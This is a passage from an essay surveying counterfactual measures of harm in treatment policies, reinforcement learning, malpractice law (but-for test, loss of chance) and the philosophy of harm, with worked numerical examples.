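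Jin and Egami test the method on an experiment in which people who believed a conspiracy theory talked to ChatGPT. The chatbot argued against the theory with some of them and had a neutral conversation with the others. The treatment succeeded if a person rated their belief below 50 afterwards, so a person counted as harmed if their rating would have fallen below 50 only after the neutral conversation.

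| Policy | People treated, out of 667 | Estimated upper limit on harm | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | 0 | 0% | 10.0% |
| Treat everyone | 667 | 3.9% | 27.4% |
| Cap harm at 2.5% | 605 | 2.5% | 25.4% |

Without any features, the upper limit on the harm rate from treating everyone would be about 10%, the success rate after a neutral conversation. The cap reduces successes by two per 100 people, out of a possible gain of about 17. It prevents at most about 1.5 cases of harm per 100 people, and perhaps none. These differences are rough, since the standard errors are about one percentage point for harm and two for success.

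### Switching patients from their current treatment

Patients often already receive various treatments and may have several others they could switch to. Scauda, Freidling and Zhao (2026), in *Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions*, use the same kind of priority score to look for the switches that most improve the average outcome while keeping the worst-case harm from switching below a limit.

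In one of the paper's examples, the best available treatment would raise the success rate of some patients in group 1 from 15% to 65%, and of some in group 2 from 55% to 95%. Group 1 gains more, 50 points against 40, but switching could harm up to 15% of the group 1 patients. It could harm at most 5% of the group 2 patients, because almost all of them succeed with the new treatment. Dividing each gain by the maximum harm gives priorities of 3.3 for group 1 and 8 for group 2, so group 2 switches first.

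With more than two treatments, a planner also has to choose which treatment to switch patients to. Scauda and colleagues prove that if the best treatment for each group stochastically dominates the others, patients should either switch directly to it or stay on their current treatment, rather than move to one in between. Dominance always holds when outcomes take two values, but it can fail with more values, in which case an intermediate treatment may be better.

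| Treatment | Score 0 | Score 1 | Score 2 | Average | Worst-case expected harm of switching everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0% | 30% | 0.6 | – |
| B | 0% | 100% | 0% | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| C | 40% | 0% | 60% | 1.2 | 0.6 |

C has the highest average but does not dominate B, because 40% of people score 0 with C and nobody does with B. If expected harm may not exceed 0.3, the planner can switch everyone to B, which gives an average of 1.0, or switch at most half of them to C, which gives an average of 0.9.

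Scauda and colleagues also rank combinations of treatment and tumour type to illustrate which combinations doctors might stop using first, using data on 987 breast cancer patients from the I-SPY2 trial. Among patients with triple-negative tumours, the cancer disappeared in 16 of 85 on the control treatment and 19 of 29 on pembrolizumab. Ranking by average gain puts only this control group in the top tier, while ranking by gain per unit of worst-case harm adds two other control groups. The data are too sparse to rely on either ranking. In simulations with groups of the same sizes, only about half of the true top three appeared in the estimated top three.

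### Repeated decisions

People with a chronic illness need a new treatment decision at every visit. Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, subtract a penalty for harm from the reward at each step, then train a policy to maximise the total. They get a single harm rate instead of a range by assuming a copula, a formula that combines two outcome distributions into a joint distribution. The formula requires the correlation between a patient's potential outcomes, which the data cannot supply.

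The test of the method uses 8,916 synthetic HIV patients, each followed for 60 months, and four possible drug combinations, one of which is the default. The results below are for a correlation of zero.

| Penalty on harm | Average outcome | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.06 | 26.8% |
| 3 | 5.32 | 12.2% |
| 5 | 5.11 | 8.1% |
| 7 | 5.10 | 6.5% |

A penalty of 3 lowers the average outcome by 12% and the harm rate by more than half. The results are similar with correlations of 0.5 and 1, but this is weak evidence that the correlation is unimportant, because the reported harm rate without a penalty is 26.8% at all three correlations, while by Li and colleagues' formula it should change with the correlation. Their harm rate is based only on the immediate outcomes at each step, so a drug that helps this month and causes resistance next year would not count as harmful this month.

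### Predicting the effect on one person

A limit on the harm rate does not tell individual patients how a treatment would affect them. Some statisticians have tried to give each person a range that contains the effect on them with, say, 90% probability, whatever the distribution of outcomes. Tao, Zhou and Yang (2026) prove in *Impossibility of Distribution-Free Predictive Inference for Individual Treatment Effects* that such ranges must have infinite average length if they rest only on the standard assumptions that the records include every feature that affects both treatment and outcome, and that everyone had some chance of each treatment.

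Suppose we fill in the missing outcomes so that treatment adds exactly 5 points for everyone. Each treated person gets an untreated outcome 5 points lower than the one observed, and each untreated person gets a treated outcome 5 points higher. The completed records fit the data perfectly, and they would fit equally well if we used 500 points. These completions can violate the assumption about recorded features, but Tao and colleagues show that no finite sample can reliably reveal the violation. A range that is valid in every case therefore has to allow for any effect.

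The theorem rules out informative ranges that rely on those two assumptions alone, but not Jin and Egami's cap, which concerns two-valued outcomes and has its strongest guarantee when the treatment probabilities are known. Knowing these probabilities, as in a trial, also makes finite ranges for individuals possible, though they are often very wide. Tao and colleagues obtain narrower ranges by assuming that a person's two potential outcomes are independent given the person's features, and that the errors in predicting those outcomes don't depend on the features.

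Predicting what an AI system will do raises a related problem. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) assumes that a system acts on an internal model of the world. It shows that the system's past behaviour gives only bounds on what it will do in new situations, and it applies the same approach to the harm expected from the system's choices.

### More deaths overall

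Sarvet and Stensrud object that using counterfactual utilities will generally lead to more deaths. The same objection applies to a cap on the harm rate. The cap changes a decision only if it keeps the drug from a group whose survival rate the drug would raise, and then more people in that group will die.

Suppose a hospital caps harm from the drug with survival rates of 49% and 21% at 5% of all patients. If the hospital knows nothing about its patients, the drug might harm up to 21% of those who take it, so the hospital can treat only 238 in every 1,000. If it knows who has mild disease, it can treat all 500 of those patients, who have the higher priority, before it reaches the cap.

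| Per 1,000 patients | Treated | Survivors | Most people the drug could harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 1,000 | 490 | 210, or 60 if severity is known |
| Cap, severity unknown | 238 | 277 | 50 |
| Cap, severity known | 500 | 460 | 50 |
| Treat nobody | 0 | 210 | 0 |

The cap leads to 213 extra deaths when severity is unknown and 30 when it is known. With severity unknown, if the drug harms as many people as the trial data allow, the cap saves 160 patients the drug would have killed but lets 373 die whom it would have saved. If the drug harms nobody, the cap saves no one and still leads to 213 extra deaths.

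Defenders of a limit on harm can reply that people accept other moral constraints that lead to more deaths. Most people think a hospital must not take one person's organs, even to save five patients. Scauda and colleagues likewise describe the harm from switching treatments as a moral loss rather than a cost like money or staff time. They want to maximise the average outcome while limiting that loss, and they consider it unrealistic to demand no harm at all. The objection that the limit leads to more deaths won't persuade someone who already accepts such constraints.

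The comparison with Billy is imperfect. The hospital knows that surgery would kill Billy, who has nothing to gain from it, whereas the drug, as far as anyone can tell beforehand, more than doubles each patient's chance of survival. The cap also guards against the worst case, so the hospital may be letting patients die even though the drug would have harmed nobody. That is harder to justify than letting five people die to avoid killing one.

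Harm is easier to defend as a way of deciding who gets treated first. Mueller and Pearl's drug harms some men but no women, and Scauda and colleagues think it uncontroversial that women should get it first if there isn't enough for everyone. The average effect is 0.1 percentage points larger in men, so giving the drug to women instead of men would save about one fewer life per 1,000 doses.

### Lower doses

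Richens and colleagues' experiment with drug doses suggests that harm can also be reduced with little loss of benefit. They used a statistical model, fitted by other researchers to data from randomised trials, of how the symptoms of schizophrenia respond to different doses of the antipsychotic aripiprazole. The outcome was the reduction in symptoms, and the default was no drug. Maximising harm-penalised utility led to lower doses that were much less harmful than the dose with the largest average effect, and almost as effective.

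A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a dose of d milligrams improves symptoms by d − d²/40 points on average, and the effects on individual patients follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of d/2. (These figures are invented, not taken from the aripiprazole model.)

| Dose | Average improvement | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| 20 mg | 10.0 | 0.83 |
| 18 mg | 9.9 | 0.62 |
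| 15 mg | 9.4 | 0.38 |

The average improvement peaks at 20 mg, so it changes very little just below that dose. Expected harm is still rising there, because the effects vary more between patients as the dose increases. Lowering the dose to 18 mg therefore reduces the average improvement by 1% and the expected harm by about a quarter.

The lower dose is still slightly less effective on average, so the argument about extra deaths still stands. But this shows that the loss can be small when doctors can adjust a treatment gradually. A doctor who can only give or withhold a drug may have to give up much more, as in the example with the 5% cap.

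The experiment also avoids the problem of an unknown harm rate by using a model of how the same patient would fare with and without the drug. A different model could fit the same trials equally well and imply more or less harm at every dose.

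## Judging harm before or after the outcome, and against which default

A cap on harm applies to decisions a doctor has yet to make. Patients and courts usually ask about harm afterwards, when they know the outcome, and the answer can then be very different.

### A lucky shot and an unlucky patient

"But You Could Have Hurt Me!" (Bowen 2022) describes a woman who plays Russian roulette on her sleeping housemate. She pulls the trigger once, no bullet fires, and she never does it again. Suppose the gun has six chambers, survival is worth 1 and death is worth 0.

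Now suppose a careful doctor treats a patient for a painful rash. Without treatment, every such patient would stay at 0.9. The drug raises 999 patients in 1,000 to 1 and kills the other through an allergic reaction that no test predicts. This patient dies. (*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) describes a similar patient.) The default in both cases is to do nothing.

| Measure | The shot that hurt nobody | The treatment that killed |
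|---|---|---|
| Expected outcome | Harm (lower by 1/6) | No harm (higher by 0.099) |
| First-order dominance | Harm | Harm |
| CVaR | Harm at every level | Harm only at levels below 1% |
| Expected counterfactual harm, beforehand | 1/6 | 0.0009 |
| Counterfactual harm, afterwards | 0 | 0.9 |

Only the last row depends on what happened. The substitutes would give the same results if the gun had fired and the patient had recovered. The drug does count as harmful under dominance, but it also counts as harmful for the 999 patients it cured.

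Someone choosing an action needs to judge its harm beforehand, and the substitutes have the information to do that. But a family asking whether the drug harmed their relative needs a judgment made after the outcome. The counterfactual measure provides both, because expected harm is the average of the harms that people would find afterwards. For the drug, that average is 0.001 × 0.9.

### Is a risk itself a harm?

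If exposing someone to a risk already harms them, the substitutes give the right result in the housemate case. The legal philosopher Claire Finkelstein argued in 2003 that such exposure is a harm. *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?* (Rowe 2021) reports her argument that people have a legitimate interest in avoiding unwanted risks, and that anyone who imposes such a risk on them thwarts that preference and so lowers their welfare, even if the bad outcome never occurs.

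Rowe replies that a risk cannot interfere with anybody's interests. In Rowe's example, Beth points a gun at Adam, who doesn't notice. A lottery machine with 20 balls will fire the gun if it draws number 13. Adam faces no risk until Beth starts the machine, and the outcome is settled once a ball comes out, so any harm from the risk itself would have to occur while the balls tumble. If a perfect predictor knew that number 13 would not come up, a guardian of Adam's interests who learned this would pay nothing to remove the risk, though it would make sense to pay to remove a harm. Rowe thinks Beth acts wrongly, but doesn't think the risk harms Adam.

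Stefánsson (2024), in *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm*, answers by redefining objective risk as the probability an ideal reasoner would assign after learning every relevant knowable fact. If someone could have predicted the draw perfectly, the probability of number 13 was zero, and Adam faced no risk. If nobody could have, the guardian may have reason to pay after all.

This answers Rowe's example, but it makes the thesis much less useful for the substitutes. If an ideal reasoner could have predicted where the bullet would stop, the housemate faced no risk either, whatever the table shows. A trial measures how often something happens among similar people, which may not be the probability Stefánsson has in mind. Adler (2003), in *Risk, Death and Harm*, argues that regulation based on risk in this frequency sense has no normative basis.

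Bowen has a different objection, which doesn't depend on what probability is. Suppose one person faces a 50% risk of electrocution and another a 25% risk, and electrocution is a harm of 100. If risks are harms in proportion to their size, the first person suffers a harm of 50 and the second a harm of 25. If both are then electrocuted, adding the two kinds of harm gives totals of 150 and 125, yet the two people seem equally badly off. Finkelstein's solution is that the harm of the electrocution absorbs the harm of the risk, so the total is 100 for each. But then the electrocution makes the first person worse off by 50 and the second by 75, and Bowen sees no reason why the same shock should harm them by different amounts.

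The numbers are not a problem if 50 and 25 are forecasts of harm, because nobody adds a forecast of harm to the harm itself. A doctor uses an expected loss as a forecast, so the substitutes can guide decisions even if Rowe and Bowen are right, though they don't describe anything that has happened to the housemate.

Bowen also questions the preference behind Finkelstein's argument, because most people dislike a risk only for what it might lead to. If it leads to nothing, it is unclear what they have lost. Zhou, in *Undesirably risky affairs*, acknowledges that most writers deny that exposure to risk is a harm, but argues that unwanted risks can be harms.

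### The but-for test

Negligence liability depends on both the conduct and the result. A claimant has to show that the defendant acted unreasonably, given the foreseeable risk, and that this caused harm. A negligence claim would fail in both cases above, since the housemate suffered no injury and the doctor did nothing unreasonable. *Negligence Without Harm* (Adar and Perry, 2023) proposes abolishing the harm requirement and letting people sue over the unreasonable risk alone. *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?* (Handfield and Pisciotta) defends the idea that existing law already rests on liability for imposing risks.

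To decide whether negligence caused an injury, courts commonly ask whether the injury would have happened without the negligence. Although this sounds like a question about one person's potential outcomes, Sarvet and Stensrud argue that experimental quantities can explain the practice. On one reading of American malpractice law, they say, a doctor is liable only if counterfactual harm was certain. Harm is certain exactly when patients with the same features are certain to die with the treatment and certain to survive without it. A trial can measure both probabilities.

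The equivalence is correct, but civil courts do not usually require certainty. A claimant normally has to show only that the claim is more likely true than not, and at that standard the equivalence fails. Let q be the chance of survival with proper care, p the chance with negligent care, and h the share of patients who would survive only with proper care. If a patient has died after negligent care, the chance that proper care would have saved them is h/(1 − p), assuming that patients who received negligent care were otherwise like those who did not. The earlier limits on the harm rate then give

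max(0, q − p)/(1 − p) ≤ P(proper care would have saved the patient) ≤ min(q, 1 − p)/(1 − p)

Suppose negligence lowers the chance of survival from 60% to 40%. The probability that it caused a particular patient's death is then between 1/3 and 1, so the survival rates don't settle whether the claim meets the standard. If the negligence saved nobody, which is reasonable to assume about a missed diagnosis, the probability is exactly 1/3 and the claim should fail. The two survival rates cannot confirm this assumption about response types.

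In practice, courts might not ask this question. *Patients Now Sue for Loss of Chance*, from the malpractice insurer CRICO, describes the usual rule for a late cancer diagnosis, which requires the patient to show that her chance of survival would have been above 50% with a timely diagnosis and that the delay brought it below 50%.

| Fall in the chance of survival | Under the usual rule | Chance that proper care would have saved a patient who died |
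|---|---|---|
| From 60% to 40% | Claim can succeed | 33% to 100% |
| From 90% to 60% | Claim fails | 75% to 100% |
| From 40% to 10% | Claim fails | 33% to 44% |

This gives Sarvet and Stensrud better support than their own argument does, because the rule uses only two survival rates. But the rule differs from the but-for test. In the second row, it rejects the claim even though proper care would probably have saved the patient under any assumption about response types.

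### Paying for a lost chance

The third row describes patients who probably would have died anyway. Under the usual rule, a doctor whose negligence removes most of such a patient's remaining chance of survival pays nothing. Under the loss-of-chance doctrine, courts treat the reduced chance itself as the injury. Massachusetts adopted the doctrine in 2008, in the case of a patient who had a less than even chance of surviving stomach cancer (Claims Journal, 2008).

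The Massachusetts jury instructions, *Loss of Chance* (2022), set out the calculation:

damages = full damages for the death × (q − p)

If negligence cuts the chance of survival from 40% to 10% and full damages are $1 million, the award is $300,000. The "more likely than not" standard still applies, but the claimant only has to prove that the negligence reduced the chance. Experts supply the two survival rates. The formula multiplies an average effect by a sum of money, so the law does use an interventional quantity here, and Sarvet and Stensrud's claim holds without any requirement of certainty.

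The formula fits less well if only bereaved families sue. When negligence lowers survival from 90% to 60%, 40 patients in every 100 die, and proper care would have saved at least 30 of them. If each of the 40 families receives 30% of full damages, the doctor pays the equivalent of 12 full awards for at least 30 deaths. Paying 30% to all 100 patients would bring the total to 30, but 60 of them survived. The doctrine measures the injury as it stood beforehand, when everyone had lost the same chance, and the people who come to court are the ones for whom things turned out badly. (In this example, a jury could avoid the problem by finding that the negligence caused the death, since the instructions tell it to consider the lost chance only if it has not.)

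American states disagree about the loss-of-a-chance doctrine. Mississippi's highest court declined to adopt damages in proportion to the lost chance, according to JURIST's *Mississippi Supreme Court declines to overturn loss-of-a-chance framework for medical malpractice cases* (2019). Hawaii took a middle course in the case of Robert Frey, who died of pneumonia two days after a doctor sent him home from hospital with a fever and a diagnosis of bronchitis. An expert testified to a "significant chance" that Frey would have done better in hospital, but the trial judge ended the case because no expert had said that he would probably have survived. Wilson (2020), in *Estate of Robert Frey vs. Robert P. Mastroianni, M.D*, wrote for the state's Supreme Court that a lost chance is not an injury in its own right, but that a jury may consider it when deciding whether the doctor's negligence was a substantial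 factor in the death. The court ordered a new trial.

### When the default is to do nothing

So far, both sides have compared the action with the same default. Some cases defeat both of them because of that default.

Beckers and colleagues imagine a military drone that bombs a refugee camp by mistake, when nearby rebels were about to attack the camp and would have killed everyone in it. Philosophers call this pre-emption, where one cause does the damage before another can. The drone plainly harmed the people it killed, but the bombing leaves no refugee worse off than doing nothing would have, so the counterfactual harm is zero. The death rate is 100% either way, so the average, the worst tail and the whole distribution of outcomes are the same too.

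Harm from inaction is also missed when the default is doing nothing. Beckers and colleagues hold that a diner in the United States who leaves no tip harms the waiter, because waiters there depend on tips. But the diner's behavior is the same as the default, so any measure that compares the two must give zero harm.

Making the helpful action the default leads to the opposite mistake. Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but decides to keep them. If giving is the default, keeping the clubs makes Robin worse off, both individually and in expectation. Most people would say that Batman merely failed to benefit Robin. The tip and the golf clubs have the same causal structure and could have the same utilities, so a measure can distinguish them only if someone supplies a different default for each.

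Standard care is the natural default for a doctor, but it has a problem too. If the doctor who treated the rash was following the guidelines, the treatment was itself the default, so the harm to the patient who died falls from 0.9 to zero.

Some philosophers compare the person with their own past instead. Zhou (2024), in *What it means for an event to harm*, holds that an event harms someone if it causes them to be worse off than before. Robin has lost nothing and the refugees have lost their lives, so this account gets both cases right. But Northcott (2015), in *Harm and Causation*, points out that if somebody stops a surgeon from curing your blindness, they harm you even though you are no blinder than before. Northcott concludes that there is no fact about harm until we say what we are comparing the event with.

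Defining harm as being in a bad enough state, without any comparison, doesn't work either. Rabenberg (2015), in *Harm*, gives the example of a genius who has only average intelligence after a brain injury. The injury was surely a harm, even though average intelligence is not a bad state.

### Causation and a default utility

Beckers and colleagues replace the default action with a default utility, a level of wellbeing that the person could reasonably expect. On their definition, an action harms someone if two conditions hold:

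- The person's outcome is worse than the default utility d.
- The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

The second condition uses a broader idea of causation than the but-for test. It lets us hold some facts as they actually were while asking what would have happened under the alternative. In the refugee camp, the rebels killed nobody because the bomb had already killed the refugees. If we keep fixed the fact that the rebels killed nobody and remove the bomb, the refugees live, so the bomb caused their deaths.

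The default utility d distinguishes harming someone from merely failing to benefit them. Robin had no reason to expect golf clubs, so not getting them does not leave Robin below d. An American waiter can expect a tip, so a waiter who gets none falls below d. For the patient with the rash, d could be ordinary health. The drug caused the patient's death, so by that default the doctor harmed the patient despite following the guidelines.

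In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers and colleagues turn this into an amount. If u is the person's actual utility and u′ the utility of the better outcome, the harm is

max(0, min(d, u′) − u)

taking the largest value over the alternatives. Suppose Alice's restaurant bill is $100 and the expected tip is 20%, so that d is 0.2. If she has only $5 on her, leaving $5 does the waiter no harm, because she could not have left more. Leaving $1 does a harm of 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04.

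Holding facts fixed can also give odd results. A self-driving car finds a stationary car in its path and steers into the safety fence, which injures its driver, Bob. His utility is 0.5, but it would have been 0 if the car had done nothing and 1 if he had escaped unhurt. If we hold fixed that Bob's car never hit the stationary one and remove the swerve, Bob is unhurt. With a default utility of 1, the car harmed Bob, although swerving was the better of its two options. Beckers and colleagues accept this, but note that the manufacturer could argue the harm was justified. They reserve "strict harm" for cases where the alternative would not have been worse. Bob replies that the car could have alerted him and that he would have steered clear. If he is right, there was a third option and the harm was strict.

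The definition shows what Bob and the manufacturer disagree about, but it doesn't settle who is right. Much also depends on d, and Beckers and colleagues give no general method for choosing it. They regard this flexibility as an advantage, but it means that two people who agree on every fact, including every counterfactual, can still disagree about whether there was harm.

### How much of this a trial could measure

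An experiment can easily incorporate a default utility. The average shortfall below it,

E[max(0, d − U)]

depends only on the outcome distribution under one action. But it includes shortfalls that the action did not cause. For both drugs with 80% survival it is 0.2, if d is the value of survival, whereas Beckers and colleagues find a harm of 0.16 for treatment 1 and 0.20 for treatment 2.

Survival rates alone cannot reproduce the causal condition. If the drone's bomb had missed and the rebels had then killed everyone, the death rate would still have been 100%. Investigators would have to record the cause of each death, as proposed earlier, and penalise deaths from the bomb. This works for pre-emption as long as they can tell the causes apart.

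Recorded causes of death can't measure harm through a missed opportunity. The 0.16 for treatment 1 is the share of patients who die under it but would have survived under treatment 2. A death record doesn't show whether a patient was one of them, and the survival rates alone are consistent with any figure from 0 to 0.20. For treatment 2, recorded causes of death would give the figure of 0.20 directly. So a trial of this kind could establish that treatment 1 is no more harmful than treatment 2, but not how much harm treatment 1 does.
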